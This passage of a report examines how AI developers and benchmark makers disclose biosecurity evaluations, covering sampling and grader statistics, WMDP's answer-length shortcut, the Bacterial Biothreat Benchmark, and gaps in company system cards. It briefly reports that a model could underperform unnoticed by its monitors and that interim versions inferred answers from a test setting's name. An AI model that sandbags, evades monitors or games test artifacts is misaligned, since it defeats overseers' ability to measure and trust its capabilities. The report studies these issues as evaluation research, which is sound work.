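With 18 flawed items the chance falls to 4.6%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the reviewer can rule out 18 or more flawed items but not 17, which would be 8.5% of the test. The table shows how the limit depends on the number of items read.

| Items read, none flawed | Flawed items that could remain among the 200 |
|---|---|
| 5 | Up to 89 |
| 30 | Up to 17 |
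| 100 | Up to 4 |

The EU's Code of Practice requires at least five random samples. For a short test, such as the 33 Deloitte questions, a reviewer should read every question.

These limits hold only if someone other than the developer controls the random draw and the reviewer recognises every flaw. A reviewer who notices only half of the flaws could read 30 items, report none flawed, and leave roughly 36 flawed items in the test. The reviewer also has to say what counted as a flaw, because an item can have a correct answer and clear wording but concern a step that no attacker would find difficult.

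The next example concerns grading. An automatic grader and a human expert each mark the same 100 answers, and each passes 60. They agree on 80 answers, of which both pass 50 and both fail 30. Agreement of 80% sounds high, but two graders who each passed 60% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two graders, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

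Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, with 1 for perfect agreement. If each grader had passed 90 answers and still agreed on 80, kappa would have been −0.11, slightly worse than chance. A developer that reports only "80% agreement" could be describing either case.

The total score would not reveal the problem, because the graders' 20 disagreements cancel out, ten in each direction, and both give the model 60%. Publishing the four counts (both pass, both fail, and each kind of disagreement) would reveal nothing about weapons and would fit under STREAM's criteria on grading. But kappa measures only whether the machine marks like the human. If the human follows a mistaken rubric, a machine that gives the same marks still has a kappa of 1.

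The last example is ISED's model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%. Anyone who knows the score and the number of questions can reproduce this with the Wilson formula, a standard method for percentages:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the score (0.83), n is the number of questions (100), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula treats the questions as independent, which they often aren't. For example, a test might contain 20 groups of five questions, each group about one laboratory procedure, and a model that knows a procedure might tend to get all five right. If the correlation between answers in the same group is 0.5, the 100 questions provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 67% to 92%.

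To make this correction, outsiders need each item's score and a label showing which items belong together. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of risky biomedical requests, labels each request by subject, scenario, style of persuasion and variant of the wording. It removes operational details but keeps these labels, so others can still calculate intervals that allow for related requests. SecureBio withholds per-item scores from developers, but it could calculate and publish the wider interval itself.

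Adding more questions would narrow the interval, but would not make the test any more valid if they all measured the wrong thing.

### WMDP as a public substitute

Test developers can also open a test to scrutiny by publishing questions about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material but less harmful. Li and colleagues tried this in 2024 with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. It cost more than $200,000 to develop.

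The questions cover three kinds of nearby knowledge. Some concern precursors, such as published research on making pathogens more transmissible, which someone would need to understand before designing a new virus. Others concern topics close to hazardous ones, particularly in chemistry, where questions on the same topic can range from harmless to dangerous. The rest concern components, such as a cyberweapon's payload, trigger or way of spreading, and a question can cover one of these without explaining how to combine them.

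Experts first flagged questions they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues removed them immediately. Two more experts then checked each remaining question in biology and chemistry, the subjects that had caused the most concern.

The filtering produced 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish, which Li and colleagues used to check the public ones. They gave both sets to two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after trying to remove hazardous knowledge from them. On the public biology questions, Zephyr's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The scores on the secret questions were similar to these each time. Li and colleagues concluded that the public set was a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

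This kind of check is valuable because outsiders can examine the public questions and use a few totals to judge how well they represent the secret ones. But the evidence is thin. It comes from two models, and with only 122 questions, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about eight points. Both sets also came from the same project and used the same format, so they would probably have produced similar scores even if the authors had misjudged what attackers need or had written options that gave away the answers.

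The options often gave away the answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, almost twice the rate expected from guessing. When they removed the questions that models could answer from the options alone, 868 of 1,273 remained. (The first version of WMDP had 1,520 biology questions.) Their baseline model scored 50% on the full set, only slightly more than always choosing the longest option.

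Other public tests have similar faults. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a toolkit that uses language models to look for them. In a sample from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the toolkit flagged 9% of questions for shortcuts and 64% for two or more faults in the writing. Some of these flags may be wrong, because a model made them.

Outsiders found the longest-option problem because WMDP was public, but the owner of a secret test could run the same check in minutes and publish the result. The owner might report that always choosing the longest option scores 26% on a secret four-option test. That would be good evidence that this shortcut doesn't work on the test, but readers would still depend on the owner to think of all the other shortcuts.

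By 2026, WMDP was less useful for judging the most capable models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open models score between 78.1% and 86.4% on its biology questions. The top two scores, 86.4% and 86.3%, are indistinguishable because each has a margin of error of nearly two points. None of the four is among today's strongest models. Li and colleagues warned from the start that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine facts into a plan. A test on which every strong model does well therefore cannot show which is more dangerous.

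A low score is also weaker evidence of safety than it once seemed. It was supposed to be more informative than a high score because a model without the underlying knowledge could probably not help an attacker much. But O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of their models' training data and found that the models, though they scored poorly on questions about it, could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly describes a reduced WMDP score as only a proxy that does not prove the dangerous ability is gone.

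WMDP is still in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework that lists it among its biology tests, and *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which proposes a newer way to test biological AI agents, chose it for comparison as the most standard reference point. It also remains useful for research on removing knowledge from models, provided researchers allow for the shortcuts. But someone would have to compare current public and secret question sets before treating scores on the public questions as evidence about scores on the secret ones, because the 2024 comparison involved models far weaker than today's, and the dangers that now worry developers go well beyond knowing facts.

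### The documented construction of a biothreat benchmark

Test makers can publish a detailed account of how they wrote the real questions instead of publishing substitutes. Three papers from December 2025 give such an account for the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, a set of 1,010 prompts for testing whether a model would help someone make and use a bacterial weapon. Most of the researchers worked at two firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group.

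In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) object that existing tests ask many unconnected questions. A model might fail 75% of a test but answer the 25% that together explain how to complete one crucial task, and its low score would make it look safer than it is. Their threat analysis therefore divides an attack into nine broad categories, such as acquisition and production, then into 27 elements and 117 tasks. Ten experts reviewed this structure and proposed the tasks. The paper lists some of their current and former employers, including the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate and the Johns Hopkins school of public health.

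Seven experts and eight people without a technical background in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask. Including non-experts made sense because the least skilled attackers may gain most from AI and would ask simpler questions. At least three people wrote questions for each task, or five if the experts thought AI could help with it extensively. Their instructions were to write realistic questions that were necessary to the task and not tied to a particular bacterium. They wrote 2,991 questions, which the researchers cut to 1,361 by removing duplicates, questions that were easy to answer without AI, and general questions about terrorism.

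*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers selected the final prompts from more than 7,000 candidates. The candidates came from people writing prompts online, exercises in which participants played attackers, and existing benchmarks. The researchers removed duplicates, poor prompts, and prompts that ordinary search tools could easily answer. The remaining prompts should show whether AI adds to what an attacker could already find, which is closer to the real concern than whether a model knows a fact.

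The researchers withheld the ordered list of 117 tasks because it might serve as a blueprint for an attack. They also removed the details of four of the nine categories from the public outline, though people with a record of work in AI safety can request the full version. Acquisition and production account for 547 of the 1,361 questions (40%), so critics who think attackers usually fail at a later stage can still object to the balance. *BioVeil MATRIX* criticises the framework for focusing on separate tasks and lacking explicit rules for when misuse becomes more serious. The paper promotes a rival framework, but its criticism requires only the published documentation.

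Other test makers have published similar principles. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in biology, recommends choosing tasks that correspond to successive steps towards harm. Readers can then see whether a test has left out a step, as long as the steps are right, but the documentation can't show that they are. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody on the project had planned or carried out a biological attack. The experts had to reason from past cases, and a real attacker might find a route that none of them considered.

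*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the finished benchmark on an open model. The paper doesn't name the model because it refused so few prompts that publicising its performance could help attackers. Fifteen experts rated the model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public, and how likely a user would be to accept them. The benchmark has no answer key, which makes a leak less harmful but means every score depends on expert judgement.

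Outsiders can use the published scales and formulas to see how much the conclusion depends on the scoring rule. If an answer counts as worrying only when it is dangerous, accurate and complete, 10.0% of answers pass the lower of two thresholds. If it counts when it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete, 47.6% do. The model gets an A under the stricter rule and a C under the broader one.

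Outsiders can also find a mistake without seeing any prompts. In the breakdown by category, the figures for the broader definition run from 75.9% to 94.4%, but the overall figure is lower than all of them, which is impossible if they measure the same thing. The breakdown probably counts answers that are accurate but incomplete, although only the researchers can confirm this.

### What only an expert reader can judge

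None of these checks can establish whether the questions represent the threat. Two secret tests could each have 40 questions, a checked answer key, reliable graders and scores that correlate well with other biology tests. Their published statistics could be identical even if one test covers the steps at which attackers usually fail and the other covers steps they could easily look up. To tell the tests apart, someone who understands both the biology and the likely attackers has to read the questions and compare them with the threat model. That person could work for a government institute, an independent evaluator or an organisation chosen by a critic, but can't be one of the question writers.

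The public would learn little from one expert's approval about how debatable the judgement was, so it would help to have several readers and publish their disagreements. A standard way of tidying data can hide those disagreements. For the bacterial benchmark, Ackerman and colleagues discarded any rating that was more than a quarter of the scale away from the median. If five experts rated the danger of an answer as 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9 out of 10, the 9 would be discarded and the median would stay at 3. The researchers report that discarding ratings changed their medians by less than 2%, which suggests that it distorted the averages very little. But an expert whose rating was discarded may have been the only one to notice something dangerous, and readers cannot tell how often this happened.

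An evaluator could publish the spread of ratings instead of an average. In an invented case, three microbiologists and three terrorism specialists read the same 40 secret questions. The microbiologists consider 34 of them relevant to the main obstacles an attacker would face, but the terrorism specialists consider only 15 relevant. An average of 24.5 would hide the fact that the two professions disagree about where attackers fail. The public could learn this without seeing any questions, and would know to treat a low score with caution.

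Some disagreements would be dangerous to describe in detail. If two expert readers disagreed over whether an obscure technique was the key to an attack, naming it would risk drawing attackers' attention to it. The evaluator could report such disputes by broad category, or give only the number of questions on which readers disagreed. Someone independent of the developer should decide what to remove, since a developer might call a damaging criticism hazardous to keep it out of the report. If there are only a few readers and their field is small, their professions might reveal who held which view, so they should agree beforehand on how to describe themselves.

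The bird flu case is a precedent. The US biosecurity advisory board published its split vote on Ron Fouchier's paper, with the reasons on both sides, before the paper appeared, so outsiders could follow the disagreement without seeing the methods.

Researchers could also use published disagreement to decide which experiments to run. In the invented case, they could ask novices to plan and carry out a harmless laboratory project, and record where the novices fail. If most fail during the lab work, the microbiologists' view of the questions becomes more credible. If most fail before that, the test probably needs more questions about planning and obtaining materials.

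## How much of the secrecy in company reports the hazard explains

A developer can publish how often its graders agreed, its margins of error and how widely its experts' opinions varied without revealing any questions about weapons. If the hazard were the main reason for secrecy, model reports would include these details and leave out only the questions, the answer keys and a few methods. Outsiders who closely read the spring 2025 reports found that much more was missing.

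### What reviewers found missing in 2025

In June 2025 Epoch AI reviewed what eight developers had published about testing their models for biological risk. As far as Epoch knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing to show whether they had done such tests, though it would have counted even a line or two on methods and results. Meta mentioned tests of its Llama 4 models but disclosed little more than that they included red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful help from a model. Anthropic published the most, with ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, compared with OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini.

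Epoch AI accepted that concern about information hazards probably explained some of the gaps in the reports, but doubted that it was "the full story", because the reports also lacked seemingly harmless details that readers needed. OpenAI, for instance, described red-teaming for biological risks without saying whether the red-teamers were experts. If they were amateurs, their failure to get dangerous help would be much less reassuring. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gave no clear risk threshold for each test.

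Anthropic did give thresholds, and one of them puzzled Epoch AI. In the trial in which people planned how to acquire a weapon, the group without AI scored 25%. Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that score, or 125%. It did not state the highest possible score, but if that was 100%, no model could have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic also expressed the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without giving a formula. Epoch AI's best guess was

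raw uplift = (score with AI − score without AI) / score with AI.

A score of 125% gives (125 − 25) / 125 = 0.8, so the two versions of the threshold agree. If raw uplift meant plain subtraction, the group with AI would have needed 105%, which is also more than a perfect score on an ordinary scale. The group that used Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the baseline. The gap between that and five times the baseline seems smaller if no group could have scored more than four times the baseline.

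There may be an innocent explanation. Anthropic could have chosen the multiplier before it knew the baseline, since a fivefold increase would have been possible from a baseline of 20% or less. Or the rubric could have allowed scores above 100%. The rubric may well be hazardous, because it presumably lists what a workable plan must contain, but the maximum score is a single number that would not help anyone acquire a weapon. The confusion did little practical harm, because Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, a decision Epoch AI considered largely justified.

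Reed and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in October 2025. They chose three of the most detailed reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked each chemical and biological benchmark against the STREAM reporting standard. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the disagreements, settled a few by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

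At least one company met the minimum for at least one test on 16 of 23 criteria, and a company earned full credit on eight of those. No company met the minimum on the other seven. (Not all of STREAM's 28 criteria apply to every test.) None of the reports contained an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion.

Combining the best parts of three reports makes each report look better than it was. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google met at most 5 of 19.

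The hazard cannot easily explain why companies leave out different information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which was equally dangerous whoever ran it. Google published confidence intervals but left out the human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic published the experts' scores but no confidence intervals.

Google's omission is especially hard to blame on danger, because the human scores for its tests were available from other researchers' publications. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added the human scores to Google's chart, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so that comparison is too favourable to the model.)

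The format of the same virology test also affected how much progress OpenAI seemed to have made. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at solving virology laboratory problems. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Both models may have been close to the highest score possible on the easier version, which would have hidden the improvement.

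OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI could still have warned readers that the format might hide differences between models. It gave a clear explanation of this kind for another test, ProtocolQA, which it changed from multiple choice to written answers.

These two reviews are not fully independent. Reed and colleagues helped write STREAM, and one of them, Luca Righetti, gave Epoch AI feedback on its review. People who design a reporting standard are likely to notice missing details and consider them important. However, anyone can check the reviews' main findings by reading the company reports.

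### Company reports in autumn 2026

Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the comparison for later models, but no follow-up has become well known. The reports have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) addresses several of the complaints from 2025. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and uses four tests to judge this.

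| Test | Questions | Threshold, based on expert scores | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge: things people learn mainly by doing the work | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

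OpenAI now publishes a threshold for every test and explains where it came from. It uses SecureBio's recommended format for the virology questions, with the scores of 36 experts for comparison. It also gives the number of experts for ProtocolQA (19) and TroubleshootingBench (12).

The last column shows how much one harmless detail can matter. Astra sometimes refuses to answer, and OpenAI counts those refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Astra crosses three of the four thresholds with this correction but only two without it. The figures for the tacit-knowledge test imply that Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. In its own tests of Astra, SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation. That would give 38 of 44 here, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. Readers can therefore see that either correction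 puts Astra above the threshold on this test, and that it would fall below without one.

OpenAI also disclosed a flaw that outsiders could hardly have found. In a protein design test, the model had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many would. The number was always one. While reading transcripts, OpenAI discovered that some interim versions of the model had inferred this from the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test partly for that reason.

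Some of the gaps from 2025 remain. The text of the biological and chemical section describes the kinds of questions but gives no complete example. OpenAI reports that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", including prompts and supporting software where relevant, but gives no further details for most of the tests in the table. It also doesn't explain who or what marked the written answers in ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench.

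The 80% threshold on the tacit-knowledge test is a "consensus expert baseline", which OpenAI bases on the most common expert answer to each question. If this means that the experts' most common answer matched the official one on 80% of the 60 questions, it differed on the other 12. On each of those, either most of the experts or the answer key was wrong. OpenAI could say which without publishing any of the questions.

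OpenAI comes closer than the 2025 reports did to stating what would change its conclusion, but it does not explain how it combines the test results. It rates Astra "High" after the model crossed three of four thresholds, without saying whether one or two would have been enough. It uses four other tests for its "Critical" level, which covers helping experts create novel threats. OpenAI set the thresholds for those tests with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary. Astra crossed none of them, and OpenAI does not say what it would have concluded if Astra had crossed one.

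Other developers also disclose more than Epoch AI found in 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) states that it describes the methods and results of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about ten pages to those risks, with separate parts on threat modelling, outside testing and whether the model deliberately underperforms. It also has a section on elicitation. The extra pages may not contain more useful details, but readers had little information on these subjects in 2025.

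Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace rare weapons experts. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, explaining that the new model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Readers can infer that Anthropic should reconsider its conclusion if a later model no longer has those weaknesses.

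OpenAI published thresholds for GPT-6 Astra that Epoch AI could not find for o3. Astra is far more capable than o3, so details of its tests should be at least as sensitive. The danger of publishing the thresholds therefore probably wasn't why OpenAI left o3's out in 2025, though the company may have needed time to decide that they were safe to publish.

### Sorting the omissions by reason

The table sorts details missing from the 2025 and 2026 reports by the main harm that publishing them could do. Neither Epoch AI nor Reed and colleagues sorted them this way, so the placement is this report's own judgement.

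| Main effect of publishing | Missing details |
|---|---|
| Would help an attacker | The rubric for Anthropic's trial on acquiring weapons; questions and answers about dangerous steps; prompts that get past a model's safeguards |
| Would spoil the test | Most questions about ordinary laboratory work, such as those in TroubleshootingBench |
| Would reveal commercial information | Methods of tuning a model for a test; custom software; data that belongs to a partner company |
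| None of these | The maximum score and the uplift formula; human scores; confidence intervals; the effect of changing a test's format; the red-teamers' expertise; the number of graders and how closely they agreed; how test results combine into a conclusion; whether the developer ran any tests |

The hazard explains the largest gap in the reports, the missing test questions, but few of the smaller ones. Most of the omissions that reviewers noticed belong in the last row, but this doesn't show that most of the withheld material is harmless. The reviewers found more of these omissions because they were looking for details that companies could reasonably have published. Counting omissions also gives a missing formula the same weight as a missing set of questions, though the questions matter far more for construct validity.

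Some details could go in more than one row. The main example is elicitation, which is easier to sort when divided into parts. An attacker could use a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, and a competitor could copy a good tuning method. It is much harder to see how either would benefit from knowing that the testers spent 40 hours on a test or gave the model ten attempts at each question. Anthropic published the time and token limits for its RNA design task, and OpenAI lists the tools that Astra could use in some of its protein and virus tests.

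The danger of describing testers' prompts also depends on which version of the model they used. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests in some areas, and in those areas it ran "Critical" tests on a version of Astra without that training. Testers with such a version don't need tricks to get past refusals, so describing their prompts should be less dangerous. They may still have found ways to make the model better at biology, and those methods could be both hazardous and commercially valuable.

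Example questions are another doubtful case. An example from the tacit-knowledge test could be risky even with the names removed, because the test covers all five stages of creating a biological threat. TroubleshootingBench is a better candidate for publication. Its questions come from procedures scientists have used in their own laboratories, and releasing one of the 156 would expose less than 1% of the test. OpenAI would still have to check that the procedure was harmless and that the scientist agreed. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a redacted example from a different biological evaluation in 2024.

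OpenAI's new "Critical" tests use unpublished laboratory data, which could be kept secret for several reasons. One dataset records how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses help a virus enter cells from different mammals. It belongs to an academic researcher who may want to publish it first. Releasing it would also contaminate the test by letting future models learn the answers. OpenAI says the experiment posed minimal risk because its viruses could not reproduce, but the ability to predict such results could be relevant to a threat. For another dataset, on a human protein, OpenAI says it took steps to avoid contamination. Readers can assess that reason, and they can expect OpenAI to release the data once it retires the test, unless the data's owner objects.

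Publishing a threshold might sometimes spoil a test, because a model that learned the threshold from its training data could deliberately score just below it. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without its monitors noticing in tests that pushed it to do so. That finding is a reason for caution about future tests, but OpenAI published Astra's thresholds despite it, and there is no sign that this risk explains why thresholds were missing from company reports in 2025.

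### Why developers leave out harmless details

Time pressure is the simplest explanation. Reed and colleagues note that developers sometimes test models under tight deadlines before release, and the same staff may have to write the report. Time pressure can also delay a whole report. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite its public promises to disclose such information. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not indicate that danger was the reason for the delay.

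Deadlines explain why a detail is missing on release day better than why it is still missing months later. OpenAI published the Astra report on 3 September and revised it on three later dates that month. One revision corrected scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly, and others clarified the report's discussion of alignment. A developer that can correct scores after release can also add a statement of how many graders it used.

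Developers may also be cautious because they cannot take a detail back once it is public. If a biosecurity team has two days to review a long report, deleting every doubtful passage is safer for the team than defending each one. Epoch AI acknowledges "genuinely difficult tradeoffs". Still, a team could decide once that numbers of graders, confidence intervals and maximum scores are safe to publish, and save its review time for questions and rubrics. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the scope of redactions among recent changes to the company's safety policy, so at least one company treats redaction as a matter for general rules.

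Another defence is that developers disclose more than they publish. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that several companies already give many details of their tests to government institutes and other outside organisations, so those tests may have had good critics. But this also shows that the companies have the information in a form that others can read. Sharing a harmless detail with a government is not a reason to keep it from the public.

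Companies can also draw more criticism by publishing details than by withholding them. Epoch AI could question Anthropic's fivefold threshold only because Anthropic had published it. Companies that published no threshold could not be criticized for setting an impossible one. A communications team might conclude that a short report is safer, even if more detail would help readers trust the tests. Reviewers can reduce this incentive by criticizing a missing threshold more harshly than a confusing one.

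Some omissions may not be deliberate. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may not have thought certain details important at the time. This is plausible for the effect of a test's format, which became clearer only after SecureBio ran both versions, but less plausible for details that critics have requested repeatedly. Some disclosures also need little space. METR's (2026) summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 opens with a short note saying that METR worked without pay and that Anthropic could review and edit the text.

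### What to infer from an unexplained omission

A missing detail is weak evidence that a developer is hiding a dangerous result, because the omission could also come from haste, caution, commercial secrecy or an oversight, and readers usually can't tell which. The omission is stronger evidence about how much the published score can support. If the missing detail could reverse the report's conclusion, readers should treat that conclusion as unproven, whatever the reason for the omission.

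For example, Astra's tacit-knowledge score would have seemed well below expert level if OpenAI had published it without correcting for refusals. So when a developer reports a low score on a weapons test without explaining how it treated refusals, readers should not take the score as evidence that the model lacks the ability, even if they trust the developer to be honest.

Some gaps matter less because readers can fill them. Anyone could look up the human scores missing from Google's report, as Reed and colleagues did, or calculate a rough confidence interval. But outsiders can't work out the maximum score in Anthropic's trial, so they should give little weight to the difference between 2.5 and five.

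The importance of a missing detail also depends on what the developer concluded. When OpenAI treats Astra as able to help novices and adds safeguards, the detail is unlikely to show that the model is more dangerous than the company already assumes on that point. It matters more when a company concludes that its model cannot yet help experts create novel weapons, because the company uses that conclusion to justify leaving out further precautions. Readers should expect the fullest reports for such conclusions.

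A detail missing from a report is more suspicious when it is harmless, other companies publish it, critics have asked for it, and the developer has had time to add it. Even then, the most likely explanation may be that the company is embarrassed by a weak test, not that it is hiding a dangerous model. Readers can ask the company for a specific number, such as how often two graders agreed. If it replies that the number is "sensitive", they can ask whether publishing it would help an attacker, spoil the test or benefit a competitor. If the company cannot name any of these effects, it has no good reason to withhold the number.
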